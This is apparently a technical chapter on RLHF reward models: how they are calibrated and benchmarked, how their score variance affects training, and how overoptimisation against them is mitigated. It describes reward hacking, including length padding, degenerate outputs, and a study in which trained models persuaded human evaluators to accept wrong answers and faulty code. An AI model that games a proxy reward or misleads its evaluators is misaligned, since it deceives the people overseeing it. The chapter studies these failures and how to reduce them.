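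The two larger reward models matched GPT-3.5's preferences more often than they matched human preferences. GPT-3.5 also judged the final policies in that study, so a policy's high win rate partly reflects agreement between GPT-3.5 and the reward model.

Small, targeted tests can find biases that an average hides. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers improve summaries with minor edits, then compared how other labellers and the reward models judged the two versions. When the edit made the summary longer, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited version higher 89.2% of the time, and people preferred it 88.6% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, the model favoured the edited version 66.0% of the time and people 76.2%, so the model gave too much credit for length. On posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, the 1.3-billion-parameter model usually gave the reference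 summary a higher score when "What should I do?" was added at the end, probably because most of the other training posts asked for advice. A small project could write a few dozen pairs like these in an afternoon.

### Calibration

Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. A reward model is calibrated if the Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between the scores into the correct probability that people prefer the higher-scoring response. To check this, Hugging Face grouped pairs of responses by score difference and plotted each group's accuracy alongside the formula's curve. Accuracy rose with the difference, as it should, but the points didn't match the curve. The researchers suspect the varied validation data is the cause.

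Suppose a reward model scores the two responses in each of 100 pairs 1.2 apart, which implies a 77% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring one, but they prefer it in only 68 pairs. The model is overconfident. Dividing all its scores by 1.6 reduces the difference to 0.75 and the predicted probability to 68%. The rankings and accuracy stay the same, but the policy now trains as if the KL penalty coefficient β were 1.6 times larger. Two reward models with identical accuracy can therefore produce different policies under the same training settings.

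### What benchmarks test

Most people who download a reward model choose it by benchmark score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unreleased questions from real users. The prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. Outside the ties section, a reward model passes a test if it scores one good response above three bad ones, so random guessing passes 25% of the time. A model with an independent 90% chance of scoring the good response above each bad one would pass 73% of these tests.

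The questions about ties, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have several right answers. The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the right answers' scores should differ less from each other than from the wrong answers' scores. Scores of 3.0 for red, 2.6 for green and 1.0 for brown would pass, because the 1.6 gap between green and brown is larger than the 0.4 gap between red and green.

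Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The best was the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, which scored 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on following precise instructions. Its score is weak evidence of how well it predicts human preferences, because most of the benchmark's correct answers were determined by checking facts, constraints and rules. Malik and colleagues avoided preference labels because they considered them subjective.

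In best-of-N sampling, a policy writes N responses and the program keeps the one with the highest reward. Across 113 reward models, with 16 responses per prompt, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with average performance on seven other tests. The benchmark is therefore a good guide for choosing a reward model if someone only wants to pick the best of several responses.

The benchmark score was much less useful for PPO. The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model against 17 reward models. The model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before PPO, and its DPO version scored 60.3. Policies trained with suitable reward models all finished near the DPO score, although those reward models' benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Some reward models with top benchmark scores barely helped, because they started from a different base model than the policy or had trained on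 different prompts. Malik and colleagues recommend copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model itself. This is easy in a small codebase, which usually builds its reward model from the policy's own SFT model.

Other comparisons also found benchmark scores to be an unreliable guide to training:

- *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, a higher RewardBench score went with worse RLHF results.
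- In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), RewardBench scores tracked reward-model quality overall, but a higher score didn't always give a better chat policy. A 72-billion-parameter reward model worked best, while a 7-billion one tended to make responses longer.
- *R-Align* (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy against two reward models with similar scores on three benchmarks. One policy kept improving and the other collapsed.

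A reward model benchmark can better predict a policy's results when it is closer to the policy's task. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies against 17 reward models. The reward models' scores on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results, while their scores on a cultural awareness benchmark explained more than 60%.

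### Why an accurate model can teach slowly

Best-of-N sampling uses only the ranking of the scores, but reinforcement learning also uses the distances between them. In this invented example, the policy writes a good, a fair and a poor response equally often and almost never writes gibberish:

| Response | True quality | Accurate model's score | Less accurate model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
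| Fair | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.0 |
| Poor | 0 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| Gibberish | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The first reward model ranks all six pairs correctly. The second ranks the poor response above the fair one, so its accuracy is 83%. But the first model uses nearly its whole range to separate gibberish from everything else, which isn't useful for training a policy that doesn't produce gibberish.

Suppose the policy has one adjustable logit per response. A gradient step with a learning rate of 1 changes each logit by the response's probability times its advantage. The good response's logit rises by 0.003 with the accurate model and by 0.2 with the less accurate one. The average true quality starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.501 with the accurate model and 0.547 with the less accurate one, a gain about 40 times as large.

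With a KL penalty, the gap remains even with unlimited training. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy produces the good response 37% of the time with the accurate reward model and more than 99.9% of the time with the other.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analyse this effect using the reward variance, which is how much the scores vary among a policy's own responses to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

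$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}$$

If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time grows tenfold. The bound applies to both the gold and proxy rewards, no matter how accurate the reward model is.

To test the theory, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with RLOO and used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from a public dataset. They also built a perfectly accurate but low-variance model by squeezing the gold scores together without changing their order. The table leaves out two of the five mixtures:

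| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the public dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfectly accurate, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training with the perfectly accurate, low-variance model raised the gold reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs, training with a proxy worked better than training on the gold reward directly. After one epoch, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. Its correlation with the average of variance and accuracy was the highest, at 0.94.

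Those correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate but slow to improve a policy, so the negative correlation for accuracy may not hold in general. The "human" preferences came from ArmoRM, not from people. High variance also doesn't help if the scores are wrong. In a second experiment, with four published reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised that model's own score the most but didn't produce the highest gold reward. The best choice among the four depended on the policy.

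The result also depends on how a program normalises advantages. In the example, dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, would give the good response an advantage of 1.22 with the accurate model and 1.39 with the other. This would remove most of the accurate model's handicap but also magnify noise. Razin and colleagues report that their theory's implications hold for GRPO as well as RLOO, so normalising may not remove the problem in practice.

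#### Mistakes that do no harm

Some ranking mistakes have little effect on training, and a few can help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows how a mediocre response can delay learning of a better one. Suppose the policy writes an excellent response 0.1% of the time, with a reward of 1, and a mediocre one 10% of the time, with a reward of 0.8. All other responses get a reward of −1. The mediocre response's logit grows 89 times as fast at first because the policy samples it more often. The policy can then keep favoring the mediocre response for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly gave that response a low score would avoid this.

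Shang and colleagues trained four small language models against 13 reward models, again with ArmoRM as the gold reward. They compared ordinary accuracy with a version that ignores ranking mistakes when all the worse responses score below the policy's average, since training usually makes such responses less likely anyway. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in gold reward better, but no version of accuracy reached a correlation of 0.4 with that gain, and some correlations were negative.

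For a small program, the most useful check of a reward model uses the policy's own responses. The check starts by sampling about eight responses to each of 100 prompts from the SFT model, scoring them, and comparing the typical gap between scores for the same prompt with β. If the gaps are much smaller than β, training will hardly change the policy. The next step is to label some of those pairs of responses by hand, because accuracy on another model's responses can be misleading. In Razin and colleagues' table, the proxy that did best on the public dataset did worst on the policy's responses.

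### When groups want different things

A single score has to treat opposed preferences as noise. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer a blunt answer and 40% a gentle one, and each person is completely consistent. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the blunt answer scores higher by

$$\log\frac{0.6}{0.4}\approx0.41$$

If the reference model gives the blunt answer and the alternative equally often, the optimal policy gives the blunt answer 60% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.1. Reinforcement learning can therefore turn a modest majority among labellers into a policy that almost always gives the majority's preferred answer. If the labellers had split the opposite way, the policy would favour the other answer just as strongly.

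A reward model's scores depend on who labelled its training data. Of the 21 labellers who answered Stiennon and colleagues' survey, about 45% were American and 30% Filipino, roughly 85% had a degree, and none was over 60. For tasks where people disagree about what is good, the researchers recommend hiring labellers from the groups the model will affect, instead of treating researchers' own labels as the standard. Those groups would then have a say, but a single score would still reflect the majority's preferences.

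Average accuracy can hide a reward model's poor performance for some users. A model that is right 78% of the time for three-quarters of users and 42% of the time for the rest has an overall accuracy of 69%. Reporting accuracy for each group only requires a record of who gave each label.

Another option is to include a description of the user in the reward model's prompt. Opposite choices by different kinds of users then belong to different prompts, and the network can fit both. This requires enough labels from each kind of user, and the program has to know which kind it is serving. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how well reward models fit individual preferences, and reports that its scores predict best-of-N and PPO results significantly better than other benchmarks do.

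A designer could also train a separate score for each group and combine them by an explicit rule, such as choosing the response whose lower score is highest. A compromise answer can win under this rule:

| Answer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Lower score | Lower score after adding 3 for group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Compromise | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Gentle | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

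Scores from comparisons have no fixed zero, so group 2's scores could all be 3 higher and still fit its comparisons equally well. The blunt answer would then win. Averaging the two groups' scores avoids that problem but still depends on their scales, so the group with more consistent labellers gets more weight because its scores tend to be further apart. Ratings on a shared scale would help only if both groups meant the same thing by a 4.

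## What happens when a model is trained hard against a proxy reward

A reward model can agree with people about most ordinary responses and still badly misjudge the few it scores highest. Reinforcement learning makes those responses common by training the language model towards high scores. The text usually improves at first, because most high scores go to good responses. With enough further training, the proxy reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls. This is called overoptimisation, and it is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target.

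### Picking the best of n responses

Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses, shows the effect without any training. Suppose the true quality of a policy's responses follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model's score is that quality plus independent noise with the same standard deviation. The reward model then ranks 75% of random pairs correctly.

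Now suppose the reward model also has a flaw. One response in 1,000 is junk with a true quality of −3, and the model gives it a score of 10. The table shows averages for the highest-scoring response:

| n | Score, noise only | True quality, noise only | Score, with the flaw | True quality, with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.49 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 2.62 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 4.16 | 1.32 |
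| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 8.01 | −1.05 |

When noise is the only error in the score, the expected true quality is the score multiplied by $\mathrm{Var}(X)/(\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z))$, where $X$ is the quality and $Z$ the noise. Here that factor is one half, so choosing from more responses still raises the expected quality, but only by half as much as it raises the score.

The flaw lowers accuracy on random pairs by less than 0.2 percentage points, so an ordinary test set would hardly reveal it. But a batch of 1,000 responses has a 63% chance of containing at least one junk response, and a junk response gets the highest score whenever one appears.

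### The 2022 experiment

The standard measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed far more labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they labelled the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold reward.

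They described the results in terms of $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The gold reward starts at zero by definition. The coefficient $\alpha$ controls the early gain and $\beta$ how quickly it wears off. (This $\beta$ is not the weight on the KL penalty.) Each method has its own pair of coefficients. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks:

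| | Distance at the peak | Gold reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ |
| Reinforcement learning | $e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ | $\beta\,e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |

The researchers proposed the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, where the KL is about 6. It then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, where the KL is about 10. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at zero KL, so it can't be right at the very start of training.

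Larger reward models did better. In reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted reward models of every size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as size increased. Small changes in $\beta$ have a large effect. In a made-up example with $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.2$, the gold reward peaks at 0.90, at a KL of 20. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.15 raises the peak to 1.55, at a KL of 106.

More comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, though the pattern was less clean. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Making four passes through the same data gave no improvement, while four times as much data helped substantially.

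Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward.

Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty. When the researchers added one, the policy settled closer to its starting point, but the gold reward at a given KL didn't improve. The penalty therefore acted like early stopping. It also let the policy reach a higher proxy reward at the same KL, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

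"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that PPO uses far more KL than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, so a safe KL for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

### What later work confirmed and revised

The same rise and fall occurs with methods other than PPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the overall rise and fall. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes, and notes that it can appear before training completes one pass through the data.

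The largest revision concerns data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain in gold reward from $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$:

$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gold reward and $p$ is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses and, in this simplified model, provide no information about any others. The best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean, so the data limits the gain however far the policy moves.

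The useful KL budget therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With $p=1$, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the budget from 9.9 to 12.2 and the maximum gain by 11%.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. With noise-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97 to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward. Plain $\log M$ fit nearly as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. They used only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, so their KL budgets don't apply directly to PPO.

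#### Language-model judges

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found overoptimisation with language-model judges too. They trained policies to write stories using online DPO, which repeatedly samples new pairs of responses for a judge to compare. Their gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes.

In one run, a 4-billion-parameter judge wrote out its reasoning before each verdict. The policy's gold rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, that drop means the gold judge would prefer the peak policy's stories to the later policy's about 85% of the time.

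Training against larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. As with ordinary reward models, a judge's accuracy predicted the quality of the resulting policy poorly. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate at every size, but policies trained against verdict-only judges reached a higher peak gold score in seven of eight matched comparisons. That advantage may depend on the choice of gold judge, because a different judge compared 80 pairs of stories from two of those comparisons and preferred the story from the verdict-only side in just 42.

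As in the wedding-party story, the gold judge's score also did not penalise obvious repetition across stories. At the peak of one verdict-only run, 94% of the stories shared the same opening line.

These experiments also complicate the finding about policy size. With reasoning judges, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked earlier (around step 130) than the 4-billion-parameter one (around step 320). By contrast, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites evidence that a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimises less than a 1-billion-parameter one under methods like DPO. The effect of policy size probably depends on the method and the reward source.

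### Two failed runs with good training curves

Overoptimisation can also occur in a small codebase. In Hugging Face's 2024 summarisation study, two overoptimised 1-billion-parameter runs reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85. For a 53-token summary, a typical sampled token would be about 2.6 times as likely as under the SFT model in the first run, and about 5 times as likely in the second.

The study used a KL penalty weight of 0.05, so the penalties were about 2.5 and 4.25 points. PPO maximises the total reward after this penalty, and both runs still scored higher on it than the other runs at that size.

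But these runs won under 20% of their comparisons. One summary began "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia" and continued without spaces. The reward curve didn't show this problem, but the KL curve did, and reading a few samples would have too.

### Longer answers

Most overoptimisation is harder to spot than missing spaces. The most common form is probably longer answers, since reward models often score them higher. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of PPO's gain came from length alone. They used TRL to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets: WebGPT (long answers to general questions), Stack (technical questions) and RLCD (conversations).

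They sorted responses into groups 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each group. Any improvement there can't come from moving to longer groups. They also ran PPO with no reward model, using only a score for being close to a target length. The win rates are against the SFT model, with language models simulating human judges:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
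| Average tokens, SFT model | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, PPO rewarded only for length | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight SFT responses | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Stack may look better partly because its SFT answers were already close to the length limit.

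A reward based only on length did about as well as a trained reward model. A preference for longer text doesn't seem to fully explain this, since on WebGPT and RLCD the policies trained on length beat picking the longest of eight sampled answers while writing shorter ones. When Singhal and colleagues removed the KL penalty from length-only training, the win rates on those two datasets fell to 53% and 51%. They suspect that the penalty discourages padding and repetition, so the easiest way to write a longer answer is to make it more descriptive.

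### Wrong answers that persuade people

If people make predictable mistakes, a policy can learn to exploit those too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on two tasks with trlX's PPO, then asked people to check the output. On the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long story was right, with the model's argument to help them. On the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct.

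After training, evaluators approved more of the model's output, though it was barely more often correct. With a reward model trained for the reading task, they accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0%. On the programming task, where the reward was whether a program passed the two simplest tests, they accepted 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6%. Some of the trained model's faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote, and tangled code made the faults harder to find.

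The reading result has a serious problem, however, because the reward model never saw the story. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found this by inspecting the code, and they report it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The policy saw only the beginning of the story, which in about 86 to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Neither network could learn much about which answers were true, so training could reward little besides convincing arguments.

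Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two reading set-ups with full stories and a newer Llama model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the proxy reward rose. The original result therefore depended on the model or other details of the set-up, as well as on the shortened stories.

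They didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain on the programming task, where about a third of the prompts were cut short. The higher error rates among Wen and colleagues' evaluators are still valid for the models they tested. These results are good evidence that training can improve persuasion when the reward source can't check the facts, but we can't infer much from them about how often this happens in a well-built program. Wen and colleagues' control run supports this reading, because when they rewarded true correctness, the model became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

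### A stronger KL penalty or an earlier stop

The simplest remedies keep the policy closer to its starting point. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model using PPO with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Raising the penalty weight from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward but improved the win rate against the SFT model.

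In other experiments, though, a weaker KL constraint gave better results. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the weight of PPO's KL penalty, WebGPT answers shrank from 230 tokens to 120, but simulated judges preferred ordinary PPO on all three datasets. Raychev and colleagues tested five settings of DPO's β, which controls the strength of the constraint, and the weakest gave the highest gold rating.

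Gao and colleagues' curve can explain the disagreement. A stronger penalty stops the policy earlier on the curve. This helps if the policy would otherwise pass the peak, but prevents further improvement if it wouldn't. Fu and colleagues' unprotected policy collapsed, while Raychev and colleagues' policies had barely moved from the reference model.

Early stopping has much the same effect and saves computation, but the developer has to know when to stop. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes an algorithm that looks for a "hacking threshold" when a program optimises responses at generation time. In a small PPO program, the developer can more simply save checkpoints and compare their responses blind with the SFT model's. With 100 pairs, the standard error of the win rate is about five percentage points, so this comparison can detect a fall to 20% but not one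 from 60% to 55%.

Neither remedy corrects the reward model, so neither raises the peak.

### When a KL penalty cannot help

A KL penalty works only if a policy can't earn a huge proxy reward while staying close to the reference model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can do both when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error grows.

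Suppose the reference model writes a response that scores above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, which is heavy-tailed. A new policy raises that probability to $10/t$ and otherwise writes as before. This adds at least about 10 to the average score. The table compares the KL with a light-tailed case, where the original probability is $e^{-t}$:

| $t$ | KL, heavy-tailed | KL, light-tailed |
|---|---|---|
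| 100 | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.082 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

In the heavy-tailed case, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as the scores become more extreme. The policy very rarely writes text that the reward model vastly overrates, and the rest of its output is no better than before. No fixed weight on the KL penalty rules this out. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that PPO would find one.

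By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy's true quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens. Independence is a strong assumption, and errors related to length probably violate it.

Tests of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, suggested that their scores are mostly light-tailed, though one test on random tokens was ambiguous. The tests also included a search for text that the larger model overrates. If a policy used the best example 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by about 0.02 at a KL of 13, which is a very small gain for that much divergence. Catastrophic failures of this kind therefore seem unlikely with those two models. A reward with an upper and lower limit, such as a classifier's probability, rules them out entirely.

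### Clipping and reshaping the reward

A program can also impose limits on a reward model's score. Fu and colleagues compared several ways to do this, along with some changes to the reward model itself. Their own method passes the score through a sigmoid:

$$r'=\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. The result is the Bradley–Terry probability that, under the reward model, the new response beats the reference. A lead of 1 point gives 0.73, a lead of 3 gives 0.95 and a lead of 6 gives 0.998, so the policy gains very little from extreme scores.

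These are the results after one pass through the prompts, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and a correction for length:

| Method | Win rate against SFT | Length relative to SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged reward | 0.1% | 2.2 |
| Clip to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 3.4 |
| Subtract the running mean, divide by the standard deviation | 0.03% | 3.5 |
| Rescale to between 0 and 1 by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1.3 |
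| Sigmoid of the lead over a reference response | 70.8% | 1.3 |

Clipping probably failed because its limits follow the running mean, so they rise along with the scores. A fixed ceiling worked better in a separate test.

Some of the benefit may come from an effectively stronger KL penalty. The sigmoid's slope is at most 0.25, so it shrinks score differences at least fourfold while the penalty stays the same. The sigmoid also makes the critic easier to train, and the method helped less with GRPO, which has no critic.

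Reshaping the reward removes the incentive to chase extreme scores, and the sigmoid version kept working over a second pass through the prompts. But reshaping preserves the reward model's ranking, so if the reward model scores a mediocre response slightly above a good one, the mediocre response still gets the higher reward.

### Controlling length

Singhal and colleagues tried several direct remedies for length. None worked in all three settings:

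- Dividing rewards by their running standard deviation, after subtracting the mean, cut WebGPT answers to 128 tokens and roughly tied with ordinary PPO. On RLCD, it won only 41% of comparisons with ordinary PPO.
- With a penalty for length, the reward failed to rise on WebGPT and Stack.
- Leaving long responses out of the updates worked only on WebGPT.
- Balancing the training pairs by length reduced the WebGPT reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing.

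The last result suggests that length was most of what that reward model had learned.

A more elaborate method, ODIN, trains one output for length and another for quality, and uses only the quality output as the reward. In Fu and colleagues' comparison, the policy trained with ODIN never beat the SFT model and wrote answers four times as long. For DPO-style methods, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that correcting for length didn't reduce overoptimisation and might make it worse. Length control can limit one known exploit, but it doesn't prevent the policy from finding others.

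### Several reward models at once

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) combines several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. As *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains, a cautious program can use the lowest score, or lower the average when the models disagree. In this invented example, three models score a good response and two kinds of junk:

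| Response | Scores | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2.0, 1.8, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Junk that fools one model | 6.0, 0.5, 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Junk that fools all three | 6.0, 5.0, 7.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |

Unlike averaging, taking the lowest score fixes the problem in the second row. Neither method fixes the problem in the third. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), combining scores cautiously can substantially reduce overoptimisation, particularly when the labels are noisy.

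*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) shows that reward models in an ensemble often make the same mistakes. Ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seed helped less than ensembles whose members also differed in pretraining. Even the more varied ensembles shared some errors, and policies exploited them. This is a problem for small projects, which can easily fine-tune one base model several times but can't afford to pretrain several.

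An ensemble also multiplies the compute needed for scoring. Averaging the weights of several reward models into one network avoids this, and it reached a 60.7% win rate in Fu and colleagues' comparison.

### Fresh labels on current outputs

New comparisons of the policy's latest responses are the most direct remedy, because they correct the reward model where the policy is exploiting it. Gao and colleagues' formula gives a rough prediction. If $k$ rounds of labelling and training each cover an equal part of the distance, and the coefficients stay the same, the final gold reward rises by

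$$\beta\,d\log k$$

With the earlier values of $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.2$, and a total KL of 20, four rounds would add 1.24 to the gold reward, and another four would add only 0.62. The extra rounds offset only the decline that $\beta$ describes, so ordinary noise in the scores would still reduce each gain.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, much smaller reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In each round, they collected preferences for 1,000 prompts, retrained the reward model and ran PPO again. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but for most methods the improvement faded after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after four.

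Training each new reward model on the comparisons from every round worked much better than the alternatives, such as using only the latest comparisons. Starting each round's policy from the SFT model was the most reliable choice, although it discards earlier progress. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover if they had overoptimised early on.
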